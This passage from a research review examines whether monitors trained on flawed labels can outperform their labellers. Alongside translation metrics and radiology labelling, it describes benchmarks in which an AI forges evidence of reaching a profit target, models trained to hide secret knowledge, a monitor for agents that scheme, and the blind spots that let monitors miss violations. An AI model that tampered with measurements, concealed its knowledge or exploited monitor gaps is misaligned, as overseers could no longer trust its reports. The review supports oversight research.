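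The models' middle layers usually represented the truth whichever name was in the prompt, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Recovery was higher in more capable models, which supports the view that capability makes the truth easier to find. Recovery was lower when the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, falling from 76% to 69% for the best method in a comparison that left out the largest model.

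Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's questions without any examples of them. They recorded the typical pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, and flagged questions whose pattern differed from it. The best versions of this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

These results show that a model can learn to reproduce a labeller's errors without losing its representation of the truth. But people who use a monitor rely on its output, and in Bob's prompts the models' outputs followed his faulty rules. Recovering the truth required a separate probe fitted to correct labels.

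Two features of the experiment also made it easier for the probes to learn the truth. Fine-tuning rewarded correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, so the models had to keep the knowledge that the probes later found. The probes' training labels also contained no systematic errors. The test therefore shows what probes learn when the truth and another pattern fit the labels equally well, but not what they learn when wrong labels favour the other pattern.

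### Measurements that all say the diamond is there

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built data sets that do include such labels. Each example comes with several automatic measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a small trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. A larger untrusted set can include examples where all the measurements are positive but the outcome did not occur, which the researchers call fake positives. The developer knows the untrusted set may contain fake positives but not which examples they are.

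One of the four data sets turns the diamond story into short Python programs. A program puts a diamond object in a vault, and other code may remove it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber's code replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other code makes the vault report a diamond's shine and print the word. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives, so a fifth of those that pass every check have no diamond.

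Another data set consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that must reach a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, telephoning the bank and reading the transaction records. In some stories, the AI forges this evidence instead of making the money.

Roger and colleagues scored a detector by the probability that it ranks a real positive above a fake one. A detector that has only learned to predict the measurements scores 0.5, because the measurements are the same in both cases. On the vault programs, a model trained on true labels easily detected whether the diamond was there, so the task was not too hard. Without true labels, the researchers' detection techniques beat simple baselines on most data sets but fell short of the best possible performance.

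The results suggest that a model's knowledge can help correct tampered labels, though not reliably. They don't show how often training would lead a system to tamper, because the researchers created the discrepancies themselves.

### Models with known secrets

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could recover knowledge that a model had learned to conceal. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both with methods that used only the model's text and with methods that examined its internal activations.

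Later that year, many of the same researchers trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). For example, one model gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers could often uncover the secret by writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue. Methods of this kind were the most effective, and they do not require access to the model's internals.

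Both studies show that a model's statements can be a poor guide to what it has learned. But the researchers deliberately trained the models to conceal their knowledge, so the studies do not show whether training on flawed labels would also lead to concealment.

Two proposals from 2026 look for hidden knowledge inside the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model, rather than a separate decoder, to report what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) searches for internal features that carry knowledge and tests whether they have a causal role. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. This figure is only as reliable as the evidence that the model had the knowledge, since a model can also answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge.

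### A proof that fine-tuning copies errors

*A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) proved a limit on fine-tuning a strong model with a weaker model's labels. The strong model mixes two concepts, such as an ordinary style and a pirate's style, and the weak labels are meant to teach it to use only one. The strong model initially puts weight w on the unwanted concept, and the two concepts' typical answers differ by δ. Each weak label is a good answer plus a random error with variance σ². Fine-tuning pulls the strong model towards the labels, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour.

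If the penalty is weak, the model copies the labels, and its squared error is about σ². If the penalty is strong, the model keeps the unwanted concept, and the theorem's lower bound on its error is about w²δ². With σ² = 9, w = 0.5 and δ = 2, these values are 9 and 1. For penalties in between, the bound can be close to zero, so the theorem guarantees substantial error only near the two extremes.

The result is consistent with the evidence that fitting removes random errors. Errors average out when many labels bear on the same thing, but in the analysis the model fits the answer to each prompt separately, using a single noisy label, so nothing it learns from one prompt helps with another. The theorem also does not cover blind spots, because it assumes that the label errors are random.

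Somerstep and colleagues propose a remedy that does combine evidence across prompts. They put several weak labels in the strong model's prompt as examples, have it write a new answer to a training question, and fine-tune it on the new answers. In one example, they asked a small model to talk like a pirate and say who had played Billy the Kid in a certain film, and it wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, after seeing other pirate-style answers, correctly named Paul Newman in the same style. Under the paper's assumptions, the error of a model trained this way falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

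The remedy works if the examples together point to the intended concept. But if a reviewer always approves one type of violation, their labels could point instead to "what this reviewer would decide", and a capable model might infer that concept and apply it very accurately.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

If a model is likely to predict its evaluator anyway, developers could try telling it which evaluator to predict. In evaluation-conditioned training, Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to every training example. After training, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any it was trained with.

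In the first experiment, they fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on political answers written from four partisan viewpoints, each labelled with its viewpoint. They then tested it with the label "unbiased". In the second, a model with 7 billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting it, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. The prompt included the evaluator's suggestibility, which was set to zero in testing. In both experiments, a control group received randomly shuffled descriptions.

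| Result | Before training | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong sums accepted | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |

The correct descriptions helped in both cases, and the shuffled ones did not. But the political model remained less even-handed than before training, so the method only partly undid the damage from the biased data. The model that scored the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote the training data, which may have affected the scores. In three of the nine training runs in the addition experiment, the model kept its original tendency to agree.

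Neither experiment required the model to go far beyond its training. When suggestibility was low enough that accepting a wrong sum earned a reward below 1, rejecting it already earned more. In the political experiment, "unbiased" lies between the viewpoints in the data, as a reader pointed out in response to *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, a blog post by the method's developers.

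The post raises two objections and answers them. One is that developers will describe their evaluators imperfectly, and the model will exploit gaps in the descriptions as it would exploit gaps in the rewards. The post accepts that this could happen, but argues that developers can more easily describe how they give feedback than give feedback that captures exactly what they want.

The other objection is that the model may not take the new description literally. It may learn that each description refers to a particular real evaluation procedure, and so treat "a perfect evaluator" as another name for the flawed procedures it has encountered. The developers are unsure about this objection, but they expect the model to give the literal meaning at least some weight, because even a little extra information about the evaluator would be useful to it.

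The method also needs evaluators that differ in ways the developers can describe. The researchers chose the biases in both experiments, so they knew how to describe them. If every label comes from one reviewer and nobody knows about her blind spot, the descriptions contain no contrast that could teach a monitor to correct it.

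## Have evaluators trained on human or automated labels beaten them in practice?

A fair test scores a monitor and the labeller it learned from on the same new cases, against a standard more accurate than either. The monitor must also have learned only from that labeller, or its advantage could come from another source. Goldberg's study of clinicians met both conditions, because he used the diagnoses only to measure accuracy. Studies of modern evaluators usually fail at least one condition. Developers may, for example, add expert labels to the training data, or let the labeller see information while labelling that it doesn't get in the test.

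### Translation metrics and human raters

WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, ranks translation systems by the scores that human raters give their output. Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers also score translations with programs called automatic metrics. Some metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings from earlier years. Others, such as BLEU, only count the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation written by a person.

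In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues compared the raters and metrics of WMT 2020 with a better standard. They asked professional translators to mark the errors in ten translations of each text, some by machines and some by people. One set of texts was translated from English to German and the other from Chinese to English. The translators read each segment, usually a sentence or two, in the context of its document. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a segment too garbled to annotate. Three translators marked every segment, and a system's score was its average penalty.

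The WMT raters had instead scored each translation from 0 to 100. Researchers and translators rated English to German, while crowd workers rated Chinese to English by comparing each translation with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese original. After WMT removed unreliable ratings, segments had fewer than one rating each on average, and the remaining ratings covered different documents for different systems.

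Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The seven machine systems for English to German form 21 pairs. The WMT raters ordered 14 of these as the experts did and 7 the other way, so their tau is (14 − 7)/21, or 0.33. The other human figures below come from the same calculation on the published system scores, and the metric figures are averages that Freitag and colleagues report. All the figures measure agreement with the experts' ranking of the machine systems.

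| Source of the scores | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT raters | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Professional translators, 0–6 scale | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Automatic metrics (average) | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Five simple metrics, including BLEU (average) | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The average metric agreed with the experts more closely than the WMT raters did in both language pairs. This does not necessarily mean that the metrics learned from ratings and improved on them, because the five simple metrics, which are not trained on ratings, also beat the WMT raters. They have the advantage of comparing each translation with a professional one and of scoring every segment.

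The WMT raters were also easy to beat. When Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers rate every English-to-German segment once, on a scale from 0 to 6, the workers' ranking had a tau of 0.81, well above the average metric's. Much of the WMT raters' error in that language pair was therefore probably random, because the ratings were few and spread unevenly over the documents.

For Chinese to English, full coverage did not help. The crowd workers' tau was only 0.14, and their average scores for the machine systems all lay between 4.83 and 5.11. Professional translators using the same scale reached a tau of 0.96. The professionals gave three ratings per segment instead of one, which explains some of the difference, but the crowd workers probably also missed errors that professionals notice.

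All these figures are based on few systems. With seven systems, reversing the order of one pair changes tau by almost 0.1, and the metrics' average correlation for Chinese to English was not statistically significant.

The metrics also agreed more with the experts than with the WMT raters. For English to German, the average metric had a tau of 0.64 with the experts and 0.44 with the WMT raters. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.44 and 0.31. One would expect this if the WMT raters' scores contained a lot of random error that the metrics did not share.

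### Human translations ranked below machine translations

The experts ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the WMT raters did not. One of the English-to-German translations was an existing human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. The experts ranked it third of ten, and the WMT raters ranked it last. For Chinese to English, the WMT raters scored only one human translation and ranked it below all eight machine translations.

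Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. If so, this error was systematic.

The metrics undervalued human translations too. Freitag and colleagues added two human translations to the English-to-German ranking, one of them the paraphrase, and one to the Chinese-to-English ranking. The average metric's tau with the experts fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for English to German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese to English. The same additions give the WMT raters a tau of 0 for Chinese to English and either 0.11 or 0.22 for English to German, depending on which standard human translation is added with the paraphrase. The metrics therefore no longer had a clear advantage over the raters for English to German.

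The metrics may not have learned this error from the raters, because a program that compares each translation with a reference will give a free translation a lower score even if it was never trained on ratings. But raters and metrics shared the error, so either would have misled anyone using it to judge whether machines had caught up with human translators.

### Have metrics caught up with experts?

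Later metrics have improved enough to compete with the experts. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) ranked metrics and human raters by their agreement with one group of expert annotators. The human raters were either other experts who marked errors in the same way or professionals who used a simpler method. Nobody belonged to two groups, because a rater's agreement with herself would have inflated the human scores.

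The study measured agreement on rankings of translation systems by soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, the standard's annotations give a p-value, p, for the hypothesis that one system is better than the other, and the competitor's scores give another, q. The pair's score is 1 − |p − q|, and the final score is the average over all pairs. For example, if p is 0.02 and q is 0.10, the pair scores 0.92. A competitor loses points for choosing the wrong system, and also for clearly separating two systems that the standard's annotations don't clearly separate.

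The table compares MetricX-23-QE, a metric that scores a translation without a human reference, with people who gave scores from 0 to 100. It also shows the other groups of experts. The scores are percentages.

| Test set | Other experts | Raters, 0–100 scale | MetricX-23-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 92.6, 94.5 | 66.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Chinese, 2022 | 80.8, 87.2 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
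| English to German, 2023 | 88.9, 93.2, 93.5 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 95.2, 95.5 | 86.3 | 88.3 |

The metric beat the raters on all four test sets, by 28 points on one and by two points or less on the others. On the English-to-Chinese set, the difference was not statistically significant. Raters using this scale had also done very poorly in an earlier comparison, and Proietti and colleagues think careless annotation was probably the cause. The 28-point gap may therefore be due more to one group of raters' poor work than to the metric's accuracy.

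MetricX-23-QE scored higher than both groups of other experts on the first test set, but about seven points lower than both on the last.

Proietti and colleagues warn against concluding that metrics have reached human parity, partly because the tests may be too easy. On a 2024 English-to-Spanish test, a metric that measures only fluency ranked level with human annotators who marked errors. Since the metric ignores meaning, this should happen only if the translations differed mainly in style. Another problem is sample size. The 2023 English-to-German set contains only 145 segments, and most of the human evaluators there did no better than simple metrics such as BLEU.

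The expert standard also contains errors. When experts compared two translations of the same segment, a second group of experts agreed with the standard on at most about 61% of the pairs, counting ties. A metric can therefore agree with the standard more often than a second expert does.

Suppose each expert's scores correlate with the truth at a, a metric's scores correlate with it at v, and all their errors are unrelated. Two experts' scores then correlate with each other at a², and the metric's scores correlate with each expert's at va. The metric therefore agrees with the expert used as the standard better than a second expert does only if v is greater than a, meaning the metric is more accurate than the experts. For instance, if a is 0.80 and v is 0.85, the two correlations are 0.64 and 0.68.

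The conclusion fails if the metric shares errors with the experts who set the standard. If c is the correlation between their errors, the metric's correlation with the standard becomes

va + c·√(1 − v²)·√(1 − a²).

If a is still 0.80, a metric with v = 0.75 and c = 0.2 also reaches 0.68, so it looks better than a second expert even though it is less accurate.

This could easily happen, because by 2020 developers had begun to fine-tune metrics on expert annotations. Such a metric can learn patterns specific to one annotation method or even to individual annotators. Proietti and colleagues cite one metric that was deliberately fitted to the raters and agreed with them exceptionally well. They conclude that a metric may rank higher in current tests either because it judges better or because it imitates the raters more closely.

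### A model trained on a radiology rulebook

To train image classifiers on chest X-rays, researchers need to turn radiologists' written reports into labels, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. A program called CheXpert does this with rules. It searches each report for words associated with each of 14 observations and uses the grammar of the sentence to label the observation as present, absent or uncertain.

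*CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the program's labels for about 190,000 reports. It then tested the rule-based program and the model on 687 reports from a different data set, which two radiologists had labelled. Both were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of a labeller's detections that are right with the share of true cases it detects. A perfect labeller scores 1.

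| Labeller | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert's rules | 0.743 | 0.719–0.764 |
| BERT trained on the rules' labels | 0.755 | 0.731–0.774 |
| The same, then trained on reports labelled by radiologists | 0.775 | 0.753–0.795 |
| The same, with reworded copies of those reports | 0.795 | 0.772–0.815 |
| The same, starting from a version of BERT pretrained on medical text (CheXbert) | 0.798 | 0.775–0.816 |
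| One radiologist, measured against the other | 0.805 | 0.784–0.823 |

The final model, CheXbert, beat the rules by 0.055 and came close to the radiologist. Training on the rules' labels alone produced the first 0.012 of that gain, and only that part is evidence of a model beating its labels. The rest came after Smit and colleagues changed the pretraining and added 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, along with extra copies made by translating those reports into German and back.

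Averaging cannot explain this small gain, because the rules always give the same report the same label. The model did correct some of their systematic errors:

- The phrase "cannot be entirely excluded" expresses uncertainty, but it matched none of the rules. The model recognised it.
- A report found "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture". The rules missed that "no evidence" also applied to the fracture and labelled it as present, whereas the model labelled it as absent.
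- The rules overlooked misspelt words such as "cariomegaly" (for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart). The model understood them.

These corrections fit Lang and colleagues' account, in which a model can correct a wrong label when similar examples are labelled correctly. A report that the rules mislabelled because of an unusual phrase or a misspelling could still resemble many reports that the rules had labelled correctly.

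The model also got some reports wrong that the rules had got right, so 0.012 is the net effect. That difference could be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap heavily. A report-by-report comparison of the two labellers would be more precise, but Smit and colleagues give one only for the final model, which gained 0.055 (interval 0.039 to 0.070).

Training on the radiologists' labels alone produced a weaker model, with an F1 of 0.705. The rule-generated labels were less accurate but far more numerous, and training on both sources worked better than training on either one.

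Even the final model scored about 0.02 lower than the rules on two of the 14 observations, lung lesions and lung opacity, although both differences could be due to chance. It scored 0.151 higher on pneumonia.

### Reward models for biological reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. Having experts label every step is expensive, so developers often generate the labels automatically. They can ask a language model to judge each step, or have a model continue from that step several times and count how often these continuations, called rollouts, reach the known correct answer.

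*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used both methods for questions about genes. A typical question asks whether reducing the activity of one gene in a certain type of human cell changes the activity of another, or in which direction. The correct answers come from laboratory experiments. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning containing more than four million steps. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the steps under three different prompts, and three smaller models supplied the rollouts. Each label was decided by majority vote, and a process reward model built on Qwen3-4B was trained on the labels.

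In the test, a model wrote eight solutions to each question and the process reward model chose the one it scored highest. Chan and colleagues then checked the chosen answer against the experimental result. They also had Qwen3-32B choose a solution.

| Method of choosing an answer | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 50.7 |
| A single solution, with no choice | 55.1 |
| The most common answer | 57.8 |
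| Process reward model | 68.5 |

The trained model scored almost 18 points higher than the judge that had helped label its training data. It also beat the judge on a type of cell absent from that data, 64.0 to 48.2.

But 50.7 measures the judge's accuracy during the test. It presumably did not have the correct final answer then, since it could have simply picked a solution that matched it. When Qwen3-32B labelled the steps for training, its prompt included the correct answer, and the rollout labels also depended on that answer. The process reward model may therefore have learned from labels that were much better than the judge's verdicts without the answer.

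Chan and colleagues also repeated the labelling with Qwen3-4B as the judge instead of the much larger Qwen3-32B, and the process reward model trained on those labels scored 68.6. They take this as a sign that combining several sources makes the method robust to weak judges. One would also expect this result if much of the useful information in the labels came from the correct answers. Combining sources seems to have mattered less, because a model trained on the labels from a single prompt still scored 66.9.

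The test also checked only final answers, although the model is meant to judge whether each step is correct. A solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer, particularly when a question has only two possible answers. Suppose a step contains a serious mistake, and a model continuing from it can only guess, with an even chance of being right each time. More than half of eight rollouts will reach the right answer 36% of the time, and exactly half will do so another 27% of the time. That model will therefore often give the flawed step a favourable label.

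Errors of this kind are partly random, and a vote among several models removes some of them. But if "no effect" is usually the right answer and the models tend to give it regardless of the preceding reasoning, flawed steps on those questions will repeatedly pass. The process reward model could learn to approve those steps without lowering its score on final answers. Chan and colleagues warn that a model that invents a plausible mechanism and guesses the right answer may be more dangerous to researchers than one that is obviously wrong.

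In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiments, the supervisor labelled new comparisons without seeing the correct labels. Students trained on its labels usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the same students reached when trained on correct labels.

### A safety monitor trained on corrected verdicts

AI developers also train small monitors on the output of larger models, because small monitors are cheaper to run. In 2026, one team built monitors for scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues a goal its overseers have not authorised. Each monitor reads a record of the agent's actions, but not its private reasoning, and scores how suspicious the record is.

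The teacher was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model. It received a detailed description of scheming and wrote an explanation and a score for each of up to 8,700 records. The developers already knew which records showed scheming or sabotage, because most came from data sets built for that purpose. If the teacher's score contradicted the known label, they had it try again with guidance based on that label. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checked the explanations, and the developers kept the best one for each record if it was good enough.

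The developers trained several monitors on these explanations. On six data sets that differed from the training data, the best monitor, based on Qwen3.5-27B, was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at ranking harmful records above harmless ones while raising few false alarms. Several newer and larger models still did better with prompting alone.

The student surpassed its teacher, but the developers had corrected or discarded the teacher's wrong verdicts before training, so the student did not have to overcome them. The teacher's explanations could still contain mistakes, since only another model had checked them. Training a student on the teacher's uncorrected first answers would show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the known labels.

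### The comparisons side by side

The scores in the table use different measures, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Monitor | Reference measure | Better standard | Reference measure's score | Monitor's score | Errors removed or kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation metrics, English to German, 2020 (Freitag and colleagues) | WMT raters | Errors marked by professional translators | 0.33 | 0.64 on average, including metrics that learn nothing from ratings | Less random error; human translations still ranked too low |
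| Translation metrics, Chinese to English, 2020 (Freitag and colleagues) | WMT crowd workers | Errors marked by professional translators | 0.29 | 0.44 on average, including metrics that learn nothing from ratings | As above |
| MetricX-23-QE, four test sets (Proietti and colleagues) | Raters on a 0–100 scale | One group of expert annotators | 66.6 to 91.2 | 83.9 to 94.9 | Unknown; the metric may share the experts' habits |
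| BERT trained only on rules (Smit and colleagues) | CheXpert's rules | Radiologists' labels | 0.743 | 0.755, possibly by chance | Some misspellings, negations and expressions of doubt corrected; some new errors added |
| Process reward model (Chan and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B, one of several labellers | Experimental results | 50.7, probably without the answers it saw when labelling | 68.5 | Better choice of final answers; errors on steps not measured |
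| Scheming monitor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Known labels | Lower | Higher | Developers corrected or discarded wrong verdicts before training |

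## Which changes to training help a monitor correct its labels?

The developers of the scheming monitor could correct their teacher's verdicts because they already knew which records showed scheming. Developers usually know much less, but they may have some information besides the reviewer's verdicts, such as a few trusted labels, other reviewers' verdicts, a pretrained model's representation of which cases are alike, or the internal activations of the model that supplied the labels. A method can correct a systematic error only if its extra information is relevant to that error.

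### What a few clean labels settle

Clean labels can provide information that no number of imperfect labels can. Li and Cai prove this with an example that has two supervisors and three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 gives every case the score 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v. The truth is either ½u + v or −½u − v. The table gives the average squared errors.

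| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Training on supervisor 1's labels increases error in the first column and reduces it in the second. But the inputs, the supervisors' scores and the trained students are identical in both columns, so a developer without clean labels cannot tell which column applies or how to mix the two supervisors' labels. The student's error is lowest, at 2, when supervisor 1 has a weight of 5/8 in the first column and 3/8 in the second. Swapping these two weights raises the error to 3, and equal weights give 2.25 in both columns.

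The developer can distinguish the two cases with a few clean labels. If she multiplies each clean label by u and averages the products, she gets about ½ in the first case and about −½ in the second.

Choosing weights for a few supervisors takes far fewer clean labels than training a whole monitor on clean labels, because there are fewer numbers to estimate. With m supervisors and weights that add up to 1, only m − 1 weights are free. Suppose that the features follow a normal distribution, that the student can express the truth, and that the clean labels have random errors with variance σ². If R is the student's error under the best possible weights, Li and Cai show that weights fitted to n clean labels give an average error of

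R + (σ² + R)(m − 1)/(n − m).

Suppose there are five supervisors, with R = 0.2 and σ² = 1. The table compares this example with a student that has 100 features and learns all its weights from the clean labels by least squares, using the formula given earlier.

| Clean labels | Error if they set the supervisors' weights | Error if they train the student |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.52 | Too few labels to fit |
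| 200 | 0.22 | 1.01 |
| 581 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The supervisors' labels help when there are at most 581 clean labels. With more, even the best mixture of supervisors has a remaining error larger than the random error from training on clean labels alone. Other methods that use only clean labels, such as ridge regression, would do better than least squares when clean labels are scarce. Li and Cai prove that using the supervisors can still beat every such method if the truth is complex relative to the number of clean labels and some mixture of supervisors comes close to it.

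Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether training a student will improve on the labels. The number of clean labels needed to find out is inversely proportional to the square of the gain or loss, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. The number also depends on how many separate questions the supervisors raise. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 clean labels were enough for either 2 or 256 supervisors when they all raised the same question. When the questions were unrelated, the number grew from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

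Randomly chosen clean labels can miss a blind spot. If a type of case makes up a share p of all cases, n clean labels include none of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The message reviewer's blind spot makes up 4% of messages, so 50 clean labels miss it 13% of the time and 100 miss it 2%. If it made up 0.1% of messages, 100 clean labels would miss it 90% of the time. A developer who suspects where the blind spot lies can avoid this by deliberately including cases from it.

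### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on true labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice with language tasks like those of Burns and colleagues. They priced true labels at $1 each and weak labels at $0.10 each. A 0.5-billion-parameter model supplied the weak labels, and an 8-billion-parameter student trained first on those and then on the true labels.

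The table shows the best average accuracy on three tasks for each budget. The second column gives the mix of labels that worked best for the basic method.

| Budget | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Basic method | With two examples in each prompt | With true labels for uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
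| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

On small budgets, weak labels alone worked best, because the student would have learned very little from the few true labels it was possible to buy. On the largest budget, true labels alone worked best. On budgets in between, a mix of the two worked best. At $257, weak labels made up 90% of the mix, with about 1,200 weak labels and 135 true ones, so roughly half the money went on each kind. At $1,025, weak labels made up 30% of the mix but only about 4% of the spending.

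Mallen and Belrose attribute the benefit of mixing weak and true labels to diminishing returns. Weak labels first move the student in the right direction, but once it has nearly converged on them, spending another dollar on true labels improves it more than spending that dollar on weak ones.

The best mixture also depends on the student, and a developer should stop buying weak labels sooner when the student is stronger. Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. With 256 true labels, training did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter student's ability to answer the questions, but it brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter student's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten true labels, the fewest that the company's fine-tuning service accepts.

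Adding two solved examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points. Whether the answers in those examples came from the weak model made little difference. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss did not help.

The last column of the table shows the effect of uncertainty sampling, in which the developer trains the student on weak labels and then buys true labels for the cases where the student's probability is closest to one half. This added about 2 points at $257 and nothing at the other budgets, and results typically varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. Uncertainty sampling is also a poor way to find a complete blind spot. The message reviewer always passes one type of violation, so a monitor that has learned her labels is very confident that those messages are acceptable, and uncertainty sampling would not select them for true labels.

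Real costs may differ from those in the experiment. The small model had trained on 8,000 true labels for each task, which would have cost more than the largest budget in the table. Mallen and Belrose also studied only yes-or-no tasks and did not test what it takes to exceed 99% accuracy.

### Weighting several sources

When several reviewers or models supply labels, the most accurate way to combine them may not produce the most accurate student. If two sources make unrelated errors, weighting each in inverse proportion to its average squared error gives the most accurate combined score, so the more accurate source gets more weight.

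The earlier two-feature example shows why. The truth is 3u + √2·v, and the student can output only multiples of u. Source A's error is √8·v, with an average square of 8, and source B's error is √2·u, with an average square of 2.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Error of the combined labels | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

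Weighting by accuracy gives A a weight of 0.2, which produces the best labels in the table but a worse student than equal weights do. The student cannot use v, so it does best when it learns from A alone. Li and Cai prove that accuracy-based weights can make the avoidable part of the student's error (the part above its floor, which is 2 in this example) any number of times larger than the best weights would.

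The same reasoning applies to adding a source of labels. Even if a new reviewer is less accurate than the others and seems to repeat their mistakes, adding that reviewer can still help if the student filters out the shared mistakes. A reviewer whose mistakes look different from the others' may add nothing if those differences disappear in training.

Developers can avoid this problem by weighting the trained students instead of the sources. They train one student per source, then use clean labels to find the mixture of students that comes closest to the truth. For the linear students in Li and Cai's analysis, mixing them gives the same result as training one student on mixed labels. The two may differ when training changes a whole neural network, but developers can still compare candidate students directly on clean labels.

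When clean labels are unavailable, developers often estimate each label source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. This method cannot reveal an error that every source makes.

### Finding wrong labels without clean ones

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to find and remove probable labelling errors using only the flawed labels and a model trained on them. The method has five steps:

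1. Split the cases into parts, usually four or five. Train a model on all parts but one, have it predict the remaining part, and repeat until every case has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, take the cases that carry its label and average the probability that the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign a case to a class if the model's probability for the class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable. If none does, leave the case unassigned.
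4. Remove every case whose assigned class differs from its label.
5. Train a new model on the rest, with extra weight on classes that lost many of their true members.

Suppose that the message reviewer misses her difficult type of violation 55% of the time instead of always. A well-fitted model then gives these messages a 0.45 probability of being a violation, compared with 0.9 for other violations and 0.1 for acceptable messages. With the usual threshold of 0.5, a monitor would pass every violation of the difficult type.

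The thresholds in step 2 are lower for violations than for acceptable messages. The model's average probability of "violation" over the messages she flagged is 0.41, because many of them are false alarms. Its average probability of "acceptable" over the messages she passed is 0.89. The model gives messages of the difficult type a 0.45 probability of "violation", which exceeds 0.41, so the method assigns all of them to "violation" and removes the ones she passed. It also removes her other misses and her false alarms. A model trained on the remaining messages would make no mistakes.

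If she misses the type every time and the model can recognise it as a separate type, the method fails completely. The model then gives those messages a probability of 1 of being acceptable, so the method keeps them all. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class, so that every violation is equally likely to be missed. The example shows that the method can still work when this assumption does not fully hold.

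Their main experiment satisfied the assumption. They randomly swapped labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with some swaps more likely than others. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images in one series of tests.

| Wrong labels in training | Trained on all labels | Trained after removing probable errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| 40% | 60.2% | 86.7% |
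| 70% | 27.0% | 32.4% |

The method also removed many correct labels. With 20% of labels wrong, it found 86% of the errors, but only 67% of the labels it removed were wrong. Out of 1,000 images, it would remove about 172 of the 200 wrong labels and about 85 of the 800 correct ones. If those 85 came mostly from unusual cases, a monitor could lose its most useful training examples.

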